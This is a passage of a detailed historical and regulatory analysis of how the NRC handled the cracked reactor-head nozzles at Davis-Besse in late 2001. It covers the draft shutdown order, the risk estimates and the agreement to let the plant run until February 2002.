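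The staff had changed their conclusion on the first principle although nobody had looked at the reactor head in the meantime. GAO could not establish why, but the wording of the slides suggests that the staff were now considering different regulations. In the order they had considered the inspection rule, which FirstEnergy had followed. The slides instead covered the ban on boundary leaks and the NRC's general design criteria, which the plant was probably violating.

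Collins found the first principle satisfied two pages after writing that the reactor was very probably operating in violation of its licence. Later in the order, he wrote that FirstEnergy's failure to inspect properly was inconsistent with three of the design criteria, including the one that calls for an "extremely low probability" of abnormal leakage.

The verdict on the fourth principle, which depended on the staff's numerical risk estimate, changed in the company's favour, but NIRS did not accept it. The group cited a status report of 30 November in which the staff acknowledged that the risk could exceed the normal guidelines but denied that it was an undue risk to the public. By the group's count, Davis-Besse still failed four of the five principles and arguably all five.

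NIRS argued that the guide required a plant to meet all five principles, so failing one was enough to refuse FirstEnergy's request. GAO thought the guide left this open. It found nothing in the guide about how to apply the principles, whether any took precedence, or what the NRC should do if a plant failed some or all of them.

Part of the difficulty was that the staff were using a guide written for licence changes to decide whether to order a shutdown. When a company's request to change its licence fails the guide's test, the NRC refuses it and the plant keeps running under the old terms. Davis-Besse could fail one of the guide's principles and still keep running unless the NRC issued an order.

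### A probable leak and a known leak

The evidence for a leak was strong but all indirect. All six other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had leaking nozzles, and GAO reported that a FirstEnergy manager agreed cracks and leaks were likely at Davis-Besse too.

Even so, the staff decided that neither leaks at other plants nor a manager's opinion was enough to order a shutdown for a violation of the technical specifications. They wanted direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, which they could get only by having the reactor shut down and inspected. GAO called this a Catch-22 and cited the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had argued that the NRC would probably never issue a shutdown order if it needed irrefutable proof in every case.

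The Inspector General, Hubert Bell, had made a similar criticism in December 2002, writing that the NRC appeared to have informally adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. In his view, the NRC should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the public was safe.

The commissioners rejected this. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied on their behalf that an order to maintain reasonable assurance "does not require absolute proof". He suggested that Bell had confused two possible grounds for the order. The staff accepted that an order based on a violation of the technical specifications would require a known leak, but they had never planned to issue one on that basis.

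The text of the order supports the commissioners on this point. Collins mentioned the probable violation, but he based the order on a potentially hazardous condition. He could do so without proving a leak, because similar reactors had serious cracks and nobody could vouch for the nozzles at Davis-Besse. Not knowing the nozzles' condition made a violation hard to prove, but it was also a reason to order an inspection.

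After the NRC commented on GAO's draft report, GAO accepted much of this. It clarified that the demand for direct proof applied to the technical specifications, not to the order as the staff had written it, and recognised that nobody had raised a legal objection to the order. The staff had therefore already found a way around the Catch-22 before they set the order aside.

But the commissioners did not fully answer Bell's finding. Bell wrote that the staff had cited the "absolute proof" standard to his investigators as a reason for letting the reactor run until February. He had not taken the phrase from the order. If he reported the staff correctly, they were defending the decision not to issue the order by pointing to a weakness in a case they had never intended to bring. Meserve explained what the law required and what the staff had drafted, but did not address what the staff had told the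 investigators.

The staff probably didn't need a known leak to allege a violation, either. The rule on orders allows the NRC to act on alleged violations, and an order can take immediate effect if there is adequate evidence. Leaks at all six sister reactors amounted to more than "mere suspicion". FirstEnergy would no doubt have answered that none of this evidence came from its own plant, and a presiding officer might have agreed. Another obstacle, GAO noted, was that the NRC did not ordinarily suspend a licence for a violation unless the licensee had acted wilfully and had failed to correct it. The staff never made the argument, so nobody ruled on it.

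The order was less firm because it was based on a potential hazard rather than a discovered leak. If somebody had found a leak, the licence would have set a 36-hour deadline for shutdown and left little to negotiate. A potential hazard was a matter of judgement, and the staff could drop the order once they felt reassured. The draft was also inconsistent, as Collins concluded on one page that a potentially hazardous condition "exists" and four pages later that one "may exist".

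### Whether Collins meant to issue the order

In his fourth finding, Bell reported that Collins had told the Inspector General's office that he never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Yet on 21 November Collins had written to Travers, "I intend to issue this Order". Bell pointed out that Travers, the Office of the General Counsel and all the other responsible staff had agreed to the order, and that his investigators had heard of no staff concern that the NRC lacked grounds for it.

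The commissioners did not believe the order was an empty threat. Meserve wrote that no senior staff member could recall Collins raising such doubts. The agency's senior managers and the commissioners had thought the NRC clearly had grounds to shut the plant if FirstEnergy could not justify a later date, and the commissioners had "no doubt" that it would have done so. Meserve also complained that Bell had treated the draft as the staff's final analysis. In his account, the staff had prudently prepared for a situation that did not arise, and had told the commissioners throughout that talks with the company were continuing.

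Most of the documents fit the commissioners' account. The staff had spent ten weeks on the order, obtained the lawyers' agreement and told the commissioners when they might issue it. Officials would be unlikely to do so much work on an order they thought they could not defend, unless they mainly wanted the company to believe they would issue it. The agreement of so many offices also makes it hard to accept that the NRC had no regulatory basis for the order.

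None of this settles what Collins intended. Meserve relied on what colleagues remembered Collins saying, and Collins may not have told them if he privately expected never to use the order. Meserve did not deny that Collins had made the statement to the investigators. The commissioners were also defending their agency, more than a year after the event and after the hole in the reactor head was discovered.

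Collins may have been thinking of the technical specifications when he spoke of lacking a basis, because the staff believed they needed a known leak to act on that ground. That would explain his remark, but the remark would still conflict with a memorandum in which he announced that he would issue the order on the other ground.

FirstEnergy changed its position before he had to choose. On 26 November, three days before the staff could have issued the order, the company indicated in a conference call that it could shut down on 16 February at the earliest, according to NIRS.

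## The risk estimate for seven more weeks of operation

Under FirstEnergy's new shutdown date, Davis-Besse would run for 47 days past the end of December with nozzles that nobody had properly inspected. The NRC's staff estimated the danger using a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it. They put the chance that a broken nozzle would lead to fuel damage in those weeks at about 1 in 200,000. That was above limits the NRC applied elsewhere, and staff later gave conflicting accounts of where the estimate had come from.

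### One accident, two numbers

The staff considered a single chain of events, in which a nozzle is ejected from the head and the emergency systems then fail to keep the fuel covered. To calculate the risk, they needed to know how often a nozzle would be ejected and how likely an ejection would be to damage the core.

According to GAO, they put the frequency of ejection at 2 in 100 a year, or once in 50 years of running. They put the chance of core damage after an ejection at 2.7 in 1,000, or 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the increase in core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages the fuel:

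0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year

This is 5.4 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

FirstEnergy supplied the 2.7 in 1,000 figure, which was close to the 2.5 in 1,000 from a model of the plant that a national laboratory in Idaho had built for the NRC. In the Idaho model, almost all of this risk came from the pumps that recirculate spilled coolant from the containment floor. Operators had to line up and start those pumps correctly, and the analysts put the chance of an error at 1 in 1,000. The overall estimate may still have been too low. NIRS told the commissioners in February 2003 that the screens protecting the recirculation system had turned out to be "grossly undersized", and argued that a new analysis would probably show an undue risk.

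The frequency of ejection was much harder to estimate. The Idaho model assumed that medium breaks from all ordinary causes would happen 4 times in 100,000 years. The staff's estimate for cracked nozzles, 2 ejections in 100 years, was 500 times that rate.

### Where the 2 in 100 came from

The staff started from FirstEnergy's assessment, which GAO's three engineering consultants later reconstructed. Inspectors had found 16 leaking nozzles at five other reactors of the same make. FirstEnergy assumed all of them had started leaking within the last two fuel cycles, or about three years at each plant. Sixteen leaks in 15 reactor years is about 1.1 new leaks per reactor per year.

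FirstEnergy then sorted its nozzles by how often workers had been able to see them, allowed a 5 percent chance that an inspection would miss a leak, and estimated how long a crack would take to break a nozzle. From these it calculated a rate of 2.58 nozzle ejections per 1,000 years. It left out four of the 69 nozzles, all at the centre of the head, for which it could not show a gap, and assumed they would not develop circumferential cracks. Three of the four turned out to be cracked, one of them circumferentially.

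The 5 percent figure was also optimistic, since FirstEnergy's contractor Framatome had estimated the chance of missing a leak at 6 to 11 percent, depending on the inspection. But the consultants found that Framatome's figures would have raised the result only from 2.58 to 2.64. The result depended far more on whether the inspections deserved any credit at all.

The NRC's staff had found FirstEnergy's evidence from 1998 and 2000 too poor to rely on. When they removed the credit for inspections but kept FirstEnergy's rates of crack growth and failure, the frequency rose to 3.4 in 100 a year, about 13 times the company's figure. The NRC has given conflicting accounts of this step. In its written assessment of December 2002, it said it had given credit only for the 1996 inspection, but in February 2004 three NRC officials told the consultants that the staff had given no credit for finding cracks.

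One of the three, Jin Chung, had then reduced the 3.4 to 2.0. The only reason the NRC could give in 2004 was that he wanted to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics". He had presumably replaced a cautiously high rate of crack growth with a more typical one. The change may have been reasonable, but it cut the estimate by two-fifths, and the NRC could not produce a calculation to support it.

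The staff also had a more independent source, William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory. He had estimated how many nozzles were cracked, how large the cracks were and how fast they grew, and had then simulated how long the nozzles would last. The NRC apparently set his results aside as preliminary. Some of its documents still cite him as the source of the ejection figure, but his numbers do not match it. The consultants asked roughly a dozen people closely involved in the case to identify the figure's source. Some named Shack, while others named FirstEnergy or one of two engineering firms.

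### From a year to 47 days

A frequency is a rate, and the staff had to convert it into a probability for the time the reactor would actually run. Forty-seven days is 0.129 of a year, so by simple proportion:

0.000054 × 0.129 = 0.000007

That is 7 in a million, or about 1 in 144,000. The NRC's December 2002 assessment gave 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000.

GAO explained the gap in two ways. According to a footnote in its report, the NRC treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gives 5.4 in a million, and then lowered this to 5.0 "to account for uncertainties". The consultants wrote that the NRC had rounded 7.0 down to 5.0, which they noted was roughly the same as using a tenth of a year. The footnote fits the NRC's numbers better, because the December 2002 assessment also put the chance of an ejection during the seven weeks at about 2 in 1,000, a tenth of the annual figure.

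Neither step is easy to defend. A tenth of a year is ten and a half days shorter than the period being assessed, and uncertainty about an estimate is a reason to give a range rather than a lower number.

Core damage would not necessarily have harmed anyone outside the plant, because the containment building would probably have held most of the radioactive material. The NRC estimated a 5 in 100 million chance, over the seven weeks, of a large early release, which is one that escapes before people nearby can get away.

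### The limits the estimate exceeded

The staff had taken their five safety principles from Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers licence changes and limits how much a change may raise the core damage frequency. According to GAO, the NRC would generally approve an increase of up to 1 in a million a year without further analysis, would want more analysis before considering an increase between that and 1 in 100,000, and would generally refuse anything higher.

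The staff's estimate of 5.4 in 100,000 was more than five times the level for refusal. GAO put the plant's risk of core damage from all other causes at between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000 a year, so by the staff's estimate the cracked nozzles roughly doubled the total.

Another NRC guide covers temporary relaxations of the technical specifications, such as letting a reactor run for longer than usual with a piece of safety equipment out of service. It limits the added probability of core damage to 5 in 10 million. The NRC's figure for the seven weeks was ten times that limit, or fourteen times without rounding.

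NRC officials told GAO that they had considered the risk acceptable because it would last only seven weeks and because the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants. GAO's report does not identify those plants. The staff did not write down this reasoning when they made the decision, although under NRC guidance they were supposed to document why they accepted a risk estimate.

In its comments on GAO's draft report, the NRC (2004) went further and denied that the estimate had exceeded the limit for licence changes. It called the 5.4 in 100,000 an "intermediate step" that showed the risk of running uninspected for a whole year, although nobody had proposed running that long. The staff had then multiplied this figure by the fraction of the year involved to get an annual average of about 5 in a million. The calculation assumed that the nozzles would pose no risk for the rest of 2002,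 after the shutdown. The result put Davis-Besse in the guide's middle band.

GAO replied that the NRC was misusing basic mathematics. Its consultants pointed out that the agency could make any risk look negligible by averaging it over enough years. They compared this to a driver who goes 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in a garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10. GAO found no basis for the averaging in NRC guidance, and no sign that anyone had used it before February 2004, by which time the consultants had already challenged the estimate. Several staff involved in the decision also told GAO that the risk estimate they used was relatively high.

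The probability of 5 or 7 in a million already reflects the NRC's valid point that seven weeks of a hazard are less dangerous than a year of it. Averaging that probability over a year turned it back into an annual rate, which the NRC could then compare with a limit written for permanent changes. The averaging period also started on 31 December. If the nozzles were cracked, they had probably been cracked all autumn, and an average over the twelve months before the shutdown would have been a good deal higher.

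The agency had claimed as early as December 2002 that the risk was within the guide's limits. That claim is hard to reconcile with the status report of 30 November 2001, in which the staff acknowledged that the risk could exceed those limits.

The NRC had a better answer on temporary relaxations, saying that the limit of 5 in 10 million was meant for equipment out of service for a few hours, when the risk might briefly exceed a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. Five hours at that rate add up to about 6 in 10 million, roughly the limit. GAO conceded that the guide was not directly relevant, but said it had included the comparison because an NRC official had named the guide as one the staff used to judge the risk.

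Two industry guides were arguably a closer fit, because they dealt with the added probability of core damage over a limited period. Under both, the NRC's 5 in a million was acceptable only with further steps to assess or manage the risk. The guide now published by the Nuclear Energy Institute also set a ceiling of 10 in a million. Without Chung's reduction, and with the full 47 days, the estimate would have been about 12 in a million. Together, the two adjustments lowered the estimate from slightly above the industry's ceiling to half of it, though nobody has shown that the staff made them to get under a limit.

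### Corrosion and axial cracks

The consultants thought the staff's most serious mistake was to ignore corrosion. The staff assumed that coolant could escape quickly only if a nozzle broke off. They assigned zero probability to a slow leak corroding the steel around the nozzle until the head gave way.

The staff had expected any leak on the hot head to dry into harmless crystals. The consultants argued that the staff should have known better, because the water evaporates more slowly as the acid in it becomes more concentrated. Wet acid can therefore remain against the steel under a dry, white crust. Coolant leaking past a nozzle also had to travel six to eight inches through a narrow gap, so the acid could concentrate further before it reached the surface.

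Published tests sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute had shown that acid dripping onto carbon steel corroded it much faster at 600 degrees Fahrenheit, close to the temperature of the Davis-Besse head, than at lower temperatures. After the hole was discovered, an NRC official said that the agency had not considered these results because the institute had never "submitted" them. The institute replied that the report had been widely available since 1998, and that the institute had not formally submitted it because the NRC charged a fee for submissions.

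The NRC had already considered corrosion in an internal memorandum of December 1994, where it accepted that coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head. It decided this was not a short-term problem because some analyses suggested the head would stay strong enough for at least six to nine years.

In its 2004 comments, the NRC defended the omission by saying that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the licensee. Its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head at earlier shutdowns, and the agency said that acid leaking onto a clean head does not corrode it. The leaks at all six sister reactors had left small amounts of dry crystals and no corrosion. The NRC added that inspectors would have found the same corrosion if the plant had shut down on 31 December.

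GAO disagreed about the clean head. In one series of tests for the 1987 industry study, boric acid had corroded carbon steel at about 0.4 inches a month with no old deposits on it. GAO also thought the NRC should have included known dangers in its model, whatever a particular licensee told it.

The evidence from the sister reactors was a good reason to think corrosion unlikely at Davis-Besse, but the staff were supposed to be estimating the probability of unlikely events. They could have given corrosion a low probability instead of none. The NRC's last point did not answer the criticism, because the estimate was meant to cover what might happen during the extra seven weeks, not how much damage had already occurred.

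The consultants probably erred in the other direction when they wrote that a proper analysis would have given "clear guidance for prompt shutdown". They knew about the hole by then, as did the NRC staff who gave the plant's condition a "red" rating in 2003. The consultants also listed eight things that a calculation would have to cover, from the growth of axial cracks to the failure of the stainless steel lining, and found that published values for some of them varied widely. The staff could hardly have estimated all eight reliably in November 2001. But even a rough allowance for corrosion would have raised the total, which was already above the limit for licence changes.

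The consultants' second criticism was that the staff had counted only circumferential cracks. This made sense as long as the staff worried only about nozzle ejection. But the consultants believed that axial cracks were the main source of the leak that corroded the Davis-Besse head. The omission of axial cracks therefore followed mostly from the omission of corrosion.

The consultants also noticed that nobody had analysed what would happen if a nozzle and its control rod were ejected while the reactor was at full pressure but almost no power. Operators keep the rods deep in the core then, so ejecting one would speed up the nuclear reaction more than at full power. This omission mattered less for the seven weeks, when FirstEnergy expected to run the plant normally.

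### How far the answer could move

The third criticism was that the staff had not worked out how uncertain the estimate was. The NRC confirmed this in February 2004. GAO's consultants thought an analysis would have shown that the uncertainty was so large that the estimate was of "questionable value".

Because the calculation is a multiplication, any error in the frequency of ejection changes the result by the same proportion. In the table, the chance of core damage after an ejection is fixed at 2.7 in 1,000, and the operating period is the full 47 days.

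| Frequency of nozzle ejection | Added core damage frequency | Added probability over 47 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 a year (ten times the NRC's figure) | 54 in 100,000 a year | 70 in a million |
| 3.4 in 100 a year (the NRC's figure before Chung reduced it) | 9.2 in 100,000 a year | 12 in a million |
| 2 in 100 a year (the figure the NRC used) | 5.4 in 100,000 a year | 7 in a million |
| 0.258 in 100 a year (FirstEnergy's figure) | 0.7 in 100,000 a year | 0.9 in a million |
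| 0.2 in 100 a year (a tenth of the NRC's figure) | 0.54 in 100,000 a year | 0.7 in a million |
| NRC limit | 1 in 100,000 a year (licence changes) | 0.5 in a million (temporary relaxations) |

A tenfold reduction would have brought the estimate below the limit for licence changes, and FirstEnergy's figure was nearly that low. Whether the plant met that limit therefore depended largely on how much credit its old inspections deserved. A tenfold increase is less plausible, because it would mean an ejection every five years at a reactor like Davis-Besse, and no inspection had found a nozzle about to fail. Every figure in the table, including FirstEnergy's, exceeds the limit for temporary relaxations.

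In briefing slides that NIRS obtained, the staff gave a range for the increase of 1.1 in a million to 1.3 in 10,000 a year. The upper figure is nearly 120 times the lower one and 13 times the limit for licence changes. The staff nevertheless placed this range under the heading "Only a small increase", and the slide does not show how likely any value within it was.

At a meeting in December 2003, several NRC staff seemed to the consultants to think that the licence-change guide already dealt with uncertainty through defence in depth, since the other barriers would remain if something unforeseen went wrong. The consultants doubted that the guide could cover unknown events so simply. The NRC also told them it believed its current estimates for nozzle cracking were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. Even if the 2001 estimate had been that accurate, the true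 seven-week risk could have been three times the estimate, or 21 in a million, which was twice the industry's ceiling.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that advises the NRC, also repeatedly criticised the staff for the missing analysis at its first full meeting after the hole was discovered.

### How officials used the number

The staff and the company both kept changing their estimates during October and November. According to NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's (FENOC's) Bulletin*, FirstEnergy brought a revised assessment to a public meeting on 28 November, the day the NRC's managers decided to accept the February date.

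The consultants identified Brian Sheron, an NRC manager, as the key decision-maker. He told them the estimate had served as a "calibration point", a rough indication of the risk, and would have made little difference unless it had been wildly extreme. Other officials told GAO they had accepted the February date largely because of the estimate. One said that the number was within an acceptable range and that seven more weeks did not add enough risk to matter under the NRC's guidance.

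An official familiar with some of the data on cracking had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. He thought there was too little for a good probabilistic decision, and he wanted to order the shutdown because he could not be sure that an ejection was unlikely enough.

The NRC did not explain its decision in writing until December 2002, a year after making it. In later comments to GAO, the agency said that its staff had compared the estimate with the licence-change guide, and that experts on metal fracture had given more weight to physical evidence, such as how much strength remained in cracked nozzles at other plants. The NRC considered this combination of numbers and engineering judgement a strength. GAO did not object to combining them, but found no mention of these experts or their weighting in the December 2002 assessment. The NRC also had no rule about how much weight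 to give an estimate, so each official could decide individually.

The consultants concluded that nobody would ever know exactly how much the estimate had influenced the decision, but they were sure it had played an important part. One official who recommended accepting FirstEnergy's offer told GAO that he had not used the number, but that many of his colleagues probably had.

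## The agreement to run until 16 February 2002

In mid-November 2001 the NRC's managers still treated 31 December as a firm limit. Brian Sheron wrote in an e-mail on 15 November that the agency could have argued for an immediate shutdown, but was using its discretion to let the plants run "to December 31st, but not beyond". *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum 2002), a critique for NIRS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes this and other internal e-mails. Two weeks after Sheron's message, the managers agreed to let Davis-Besse run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the limit.

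The threat of an order had already worked on Dominion Energy. The company owned Surry Unit 2 and North Anna Unit 2, two of the reactors for which the staff had found the answers to the bulletin unsatisfactory. By early November it had agreed to shut both down for inspection before the end of the year. Gunter and Lochbaum thought that the NRC had been bluffing, and that FirstEnergy called its bluff and won.

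### The week of 26 November

FirstEnergy may have been willing to shut down Davis-Besse without an order. The president of its nuclear subsidiary told the Inspector General that he had spoken to Samuel Collins shortly before the draft order went to the commissioners on 21 November, and had told him that an order was unnecessary. He said the company would shut the reactor down before 31 December if the NRC's engineers still doubted that it could run safely until late March, and that a telephone call would be enough. Collins confirmed that FirstEnergy had offered to stop without an order.

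Collins's memorandum of 21 November shows that the engineers still doubted it, but apparently nobody at the NRC made that call. The company's message may have been less clear at the time than the president later remembered. According to an NRC memorandum of the same day, he had also told Collins that a shutdown before February would have a significant impact, and that February would be easier because replacement fuel would be available. Collins therefore already knew that FirstEnergy would prefer February if it could not have March.

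The company named 16 February in the conference call on Monday 26 November. By then it must also have suggested running the reactor slightly cooler, because Allen Hiser of the NRC e-mailed a colleague that day about how this would affect the cracks.

On or about Tuesday 27 November, Collins had a senior manager telephone the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary. The manager told him that a shutdown order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether FirstEnergy could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. By that afternoon the staff had a list of proposals. GAO dated the offer to the day after the call, probably because FirstEnergy presented it formally at a public meeting in Rockville on Wednesday 28 November. The e-mails suggest that bargaining had begun before the call, and that the call led to a fuller offer.

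Until then, the staff had mainly asked FirstEnergy for evidence that its nozzles were sound. But the company could answer the manager's 27 November question without learning anything new about the nozzles. At the public meeting, FirstEnergy presented a revised risk assessment in which it estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, depending on the analysis, although its licence did not permit any to leak.

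The NRC's staff met privately after the public meeting, and on Thursday Collins decided to accept the offer. FirstEnergy put its commitments in writing on Friday, and the NRC formally accepted them on Tuesday 4 December. *Supplemental Information Regarding Inspection Plans and Commitments for the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power*, a draft of FirstEnergy's letter, describes the commitments as a record of telephone conversations with the NRC that week. The NRC's index of released records lists the final version under a title that refers to the public meeting instead. The two sides had already been discussing the offer by telephone before that meeting.

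### The earlier date and the cooler reactor

FirstEnergy made five commitments. It would begin refuelling six weeks early, run the reactor cooler until then, inspect and test every nozzle during the shutdown, postpone maintenance on emergency equipment, and prepare its operators better for an accident. It also promised to cut out samples for study if it found cracks. The NRC had wanted the inspection since August, but an inspection during the shutdown could not make the reactor any safer before 16 February.

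FirstEnergy said it could not get the fuel to start refuelling sooner. The new date was a real concession, since it removed 42 of the 89 extra days the company had wanted under its original plan to run until 30 March.

The other proposal that might slow the cracks was to lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit. The reactor head is about as hot as this water, and FirstEnergy claimed the change would make the cracks grow 16 percent more slowly.

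Rich Barrett of the NRC combined the two proposals in an e-mail on 27 November. He used one month of crack growth at 605 degrees as the unit and compared how much the cracks would grow before each possible shutdown date. The third row of the table separates the effect of the earlier date from that of the lower temperature.

| Shutdown date and temperature | Crack growth from late November |
|---|---|
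| 31 December, 605 degrees (draft order) | 1 unit |
| 16 February, 598 degrees (FirstEnergy's offer) | 2.1 units |
| 16 February, 605 degrees | 2.5 units |
| 31 March, 605 degrees (FirstEnergy's original plan) | 4 units |

Barrett called the offer "a pretty good compromise". It fell between the two sides' positions, though it allowed twice as much crack growth as the order would have. Most of the improvement on FirstEnergy's original plan came from the earlier date, which reduced growth by 1.5 units. The lower temperature reduced it by only another 0.4. Barrett's units measured only crack growth, and nobody knew how long the cracks already were, so a compromise was not necessarily safe.

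Hiser estimated that running the reactor cooler would reduce a crack's growth around the nozzle by about 0.8 degrees of arc a month, or less than two degrees over two months. One NRC official told GAO that such a small drop in temperature over seven weeks would have little effect on the cracks, and dismissed FirstEnergy's measures as "window dressing".

The same figures also support the NRC's decision. If a 16 percent reduction slowed a crack's growth by 0.8 degrees a month, the staff were assuming that cracks normally grew about five degrees a month. A crack would have grown about eight degrees in the extra 47 days, or between six and seven at the lower temperature. A crack of 165 degrees, like the long ones at Oconee, would have reached roughly 172. The staff had some reason to think that seven weeks would make little difference to a crack, but they could not know whether Davis-Besse already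 had a much longer one.

Staff gave the Inspector General conflicting opinions on both measures. Several thought it was intuitive that less time and a lower temperature would help. Others, including senior managers, doubted that either measure had significant value. The Inspector General found little written analysis that could have settled the question.

The staff had handled the extra time at D.C. Cook Unit 2 more carefully. By 5 November, its owner had given them detailed results from earlier inspections of the reactor head, and the staff's status report that day listed only Davis-Besse's answer as unacceptable. On 14 November, the staff still briefed the commissioners' assistants on proposed orders for both plants. They later settled on a 19 January shutdown date for D.C. Cook.

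It was reasonable to credit D.C. Cook with the time it had spent shut down, because the cracks would have grown very little while the reactor was cold. By the same reasoning, the lower temperature at Davis-Besse offset about 12 days of normal running, but the NRC allowed FirstEnergy 47 extra days. The D.C. Cook agreement also weakened the staff's position, because they could no longer tell FirstEnergy that every other plant had to finish by 31 December.

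### An operator with other duties

FirstEnergy's last two measures might have kept a broken nozzle from leading to fuel damage, though they would not have slowed the cracks. The company claimed that each would reduce the chance of fuel damage after a break by 17 percent.

One measure was to postpone maintenance and testing of the emergency pumps until the refuelling, so that a pump was less likely to be out of service when the operators needed it. Gunter and Lochbaum found this inconsistent, because companies often asked the NRC to let them do more maintenance while a reactor was running, arguing that this made the equipment more reliable. But both claims could be true, because postponing maintenance for a few weeks can keep a pump available even if postponing it for a year would make the pump less reliable.

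The other measure FirstEnergy offered was a "dedicated operator" to switch the emergency pumps from the storage tank to the spilled water on the containment floor after a large leak. The plant's risk studies attributed about 80 percent of the risk of core damage to a failure of this step. GAO reported that NRC staff thought the dedicated operator would significantly reduce risk, unlike the other measures.

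They had misunderstood the offer. On 7 December, three days after the NRC formally accepted it, Christine Lipa of the NRC forwarded a message saying inspectors at the plant had learned that FirstEnergy was not adding anyone to the shift. Each day it would assign the task to one of its operators who did not hold an NRC licence and brief that operator, who would still do the usual rounds and other duties.

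The staff asked Gareth Parry, one of the agency's risk analysts, whether this still helped. He replied on 13 December that the whole control room crew would already be concentrating on such a critical step. He thought the dedicated operator could add at most "another pair of eyes" to watch the tank level, and he could not imagine that this made the plant significantly safer. Six days later Jin Chung wrote more favourably that the briefing, practice with the procedure and a checklist would reduce errors and delay.

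The NRC and FirstEnergy eventually agreed on what the operator would do, but the Inspector General found no sign that the staff then revised their risk analysis. In January 2003, Meserve replied for the commissioners that the two sides had quickly cleared up the misunderstanding and that it had not affected the assumptions or results of the risk assessment. The slides from the staff's briefing on 30 November support him, because they give the increase in core damage frequency without any compensatory measures.

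Staff had told the Inspector General that they based the decision on their analysis of these measures. But if they had not relied on the measures in estimating the risk, the measures could not explain why the risk had become acceptable. Even if the two 17 percent reductions were accepted, together they would have lowered the estimated risk by less than a third, not enough to bring it within the NRC's limit for licence changes. The decision therefore depended mainly on the shorter period of operation and on the staff's belief that a nozzle was unlikely to break during that period.

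### Two votes on 28 November

After the public meeting, an associate director in Collins's office called together 12 to 16 NRC staff, including managers, lawyers, and experts in materials and risk assessment. They met for several hours, but Collins left before the associate director asked for their views. The Inspector General reconstructed the meeting from interviews.

The staff debated how much FirstEnergy's measures would help, how quickly the cracks would grow, and how large a crack would have to be for the nozzle to come out. The associate director then asked them to choose between accepting the company's offer and going ahead with the order. Three people, whom the Inspector General did not name, voted for the order.

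The associate director then held a second vote on a narrower question. He asked whether the staff thought Davis-Besse would have a nozzle ejection, or another event significant to safety, if it ran until 16 February. Everyone agreed that an ejection was unlikely and that there was "no significant safety concern" that would rule out running until then.

The three who had voted for the order could give this answer without changing their minds, because they could believe that an accident probably would not happen and still think the company had failed to show that the plant was safe. The official who told GAO that he wanted the order because the data were insufficient could have held that view without expecting an ejection.

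The second question also reversed the burden of proof that the NRC had placed on FirstEnergy in the summer. A senior official told the Inspector General that the agency had, in essence, asked the licensees to explain why they did not have this problem. In the draft order, Collins had found FirstEnergy's explanation inadequate. On 28 November, the staff instead had to say whether they expected something to go wrong. The main argument for the order had been that the staff knew too little about the nozzles. Now, if they knew too little to predict an accident, that counted in favour of letting the reactor run.

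"Unlikely" was also a much weaker standard than the NRC's design criteria, which call for an extremely low probability of failure. The staff's own estimate of about 2 in 1,000 made an ejection unlikely, but it also implied a risk of core damage above the agency's usual limits.

On 29 November Collins asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the result. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a Differing Professional View or Differing Professional Opinion, the NRC's formal ways of recording disagreement. Their answer left unclear whether they still objected. Collins then concluded that there was enough information to justify operation until February, and told the commissioners that the staff and the company had reached a mutually acceptable resolution.

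The commissioners later relied heavily on the second vote. Meserve complained that the Inspector General had left the unanimous agreement out of his findings, and he presented it as proof that the staff had put safety first. The agreement does show that nobody at the meeting was knowingly accepting a probable accident, but three of the staff had just voted for the order, so it does not show that they all thought FirstEnergy had justified the delay.

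But the wording of the second question probably did not decide the outcome. Most of those present had apparently favoured accepting the offer in the first vote, when they could have chosen a shutdown order instead. The second vote mainly made the recommendation unanimous.

Gunter and Lochbaum objected that the staff had reversed themselves within a day and could not have studied the offer properly. The staff had studied nozzle cracking for months and had begun considering the lower temperature by 26 November, but they had much less time to check what FirstEnergy meant by its promises. They accepted the promise of a dedicated operator without knowing that the operator would have other work.

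### The explanation that arrived a year later

The NRC's guidance required the staff to record the data and methods they used, the basis for their decision, and what happened at important meetings. GAO noted that these records were supposed to be detailed enough for "proper scrutiny" by outside agencies and had to cover decisions made orally.

The NRC's index lists nine drafts of the shutdown order and many e-mails about its wording. But the staff could not give the Inspector General a summary of the meeting at which they decided not to recommend the order, a list of those present, or any record of the votes and discussion. He also found no analysis from that autumn of how much FirstEnergy's measures would reduce the risk.

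GAO looked for an explanation of how the measures affected the five safety principles the staff had applied in the order. An NRC official said once the agency had decided against the order, the staff needed to discuss how their assessment of those principles had changed. GAO found no record of such a discussion. Other NRC officials defended the process by pointing out that the agency used it for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year.

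In its acceptance letter of 4 December 2001, the NRC promised to send FirstEnergy its assessment soon. John Zwolinski, a senior manager in the reactor office, sent the assessment to the company's chief operating officer a year later, in December 2002. NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2002* (2002) dates it 3 December, as does Meserve, while the Inspector General gives 2 December. Zwolinski called the delay an "oversight" and wrote that the staff had failed to finish documenting their reasons after sending the acceptance letter.

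In the assessment's four-page evaluation, the staff concluded that the chance of a nozzle ejection during the extra weeks had been acceptably small. They cited the small cracks found at other plants and their own preliminary projections of crack growth, and argued that seven weeks would not have made the cracks appreciably larger. They gave their risk estimates but did not show how they calculated them.

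The NRC staff also did not fully explain how Davis-Besse had met the five principles. The only argument GAO found was that the public would be adequately protected if a nozzle failure was unlikely. The staff acknowledged the requirement for an extremely low probability of failure at the pressure boundary, but did not believe FirstEnergy needed to show strict compliance with it.

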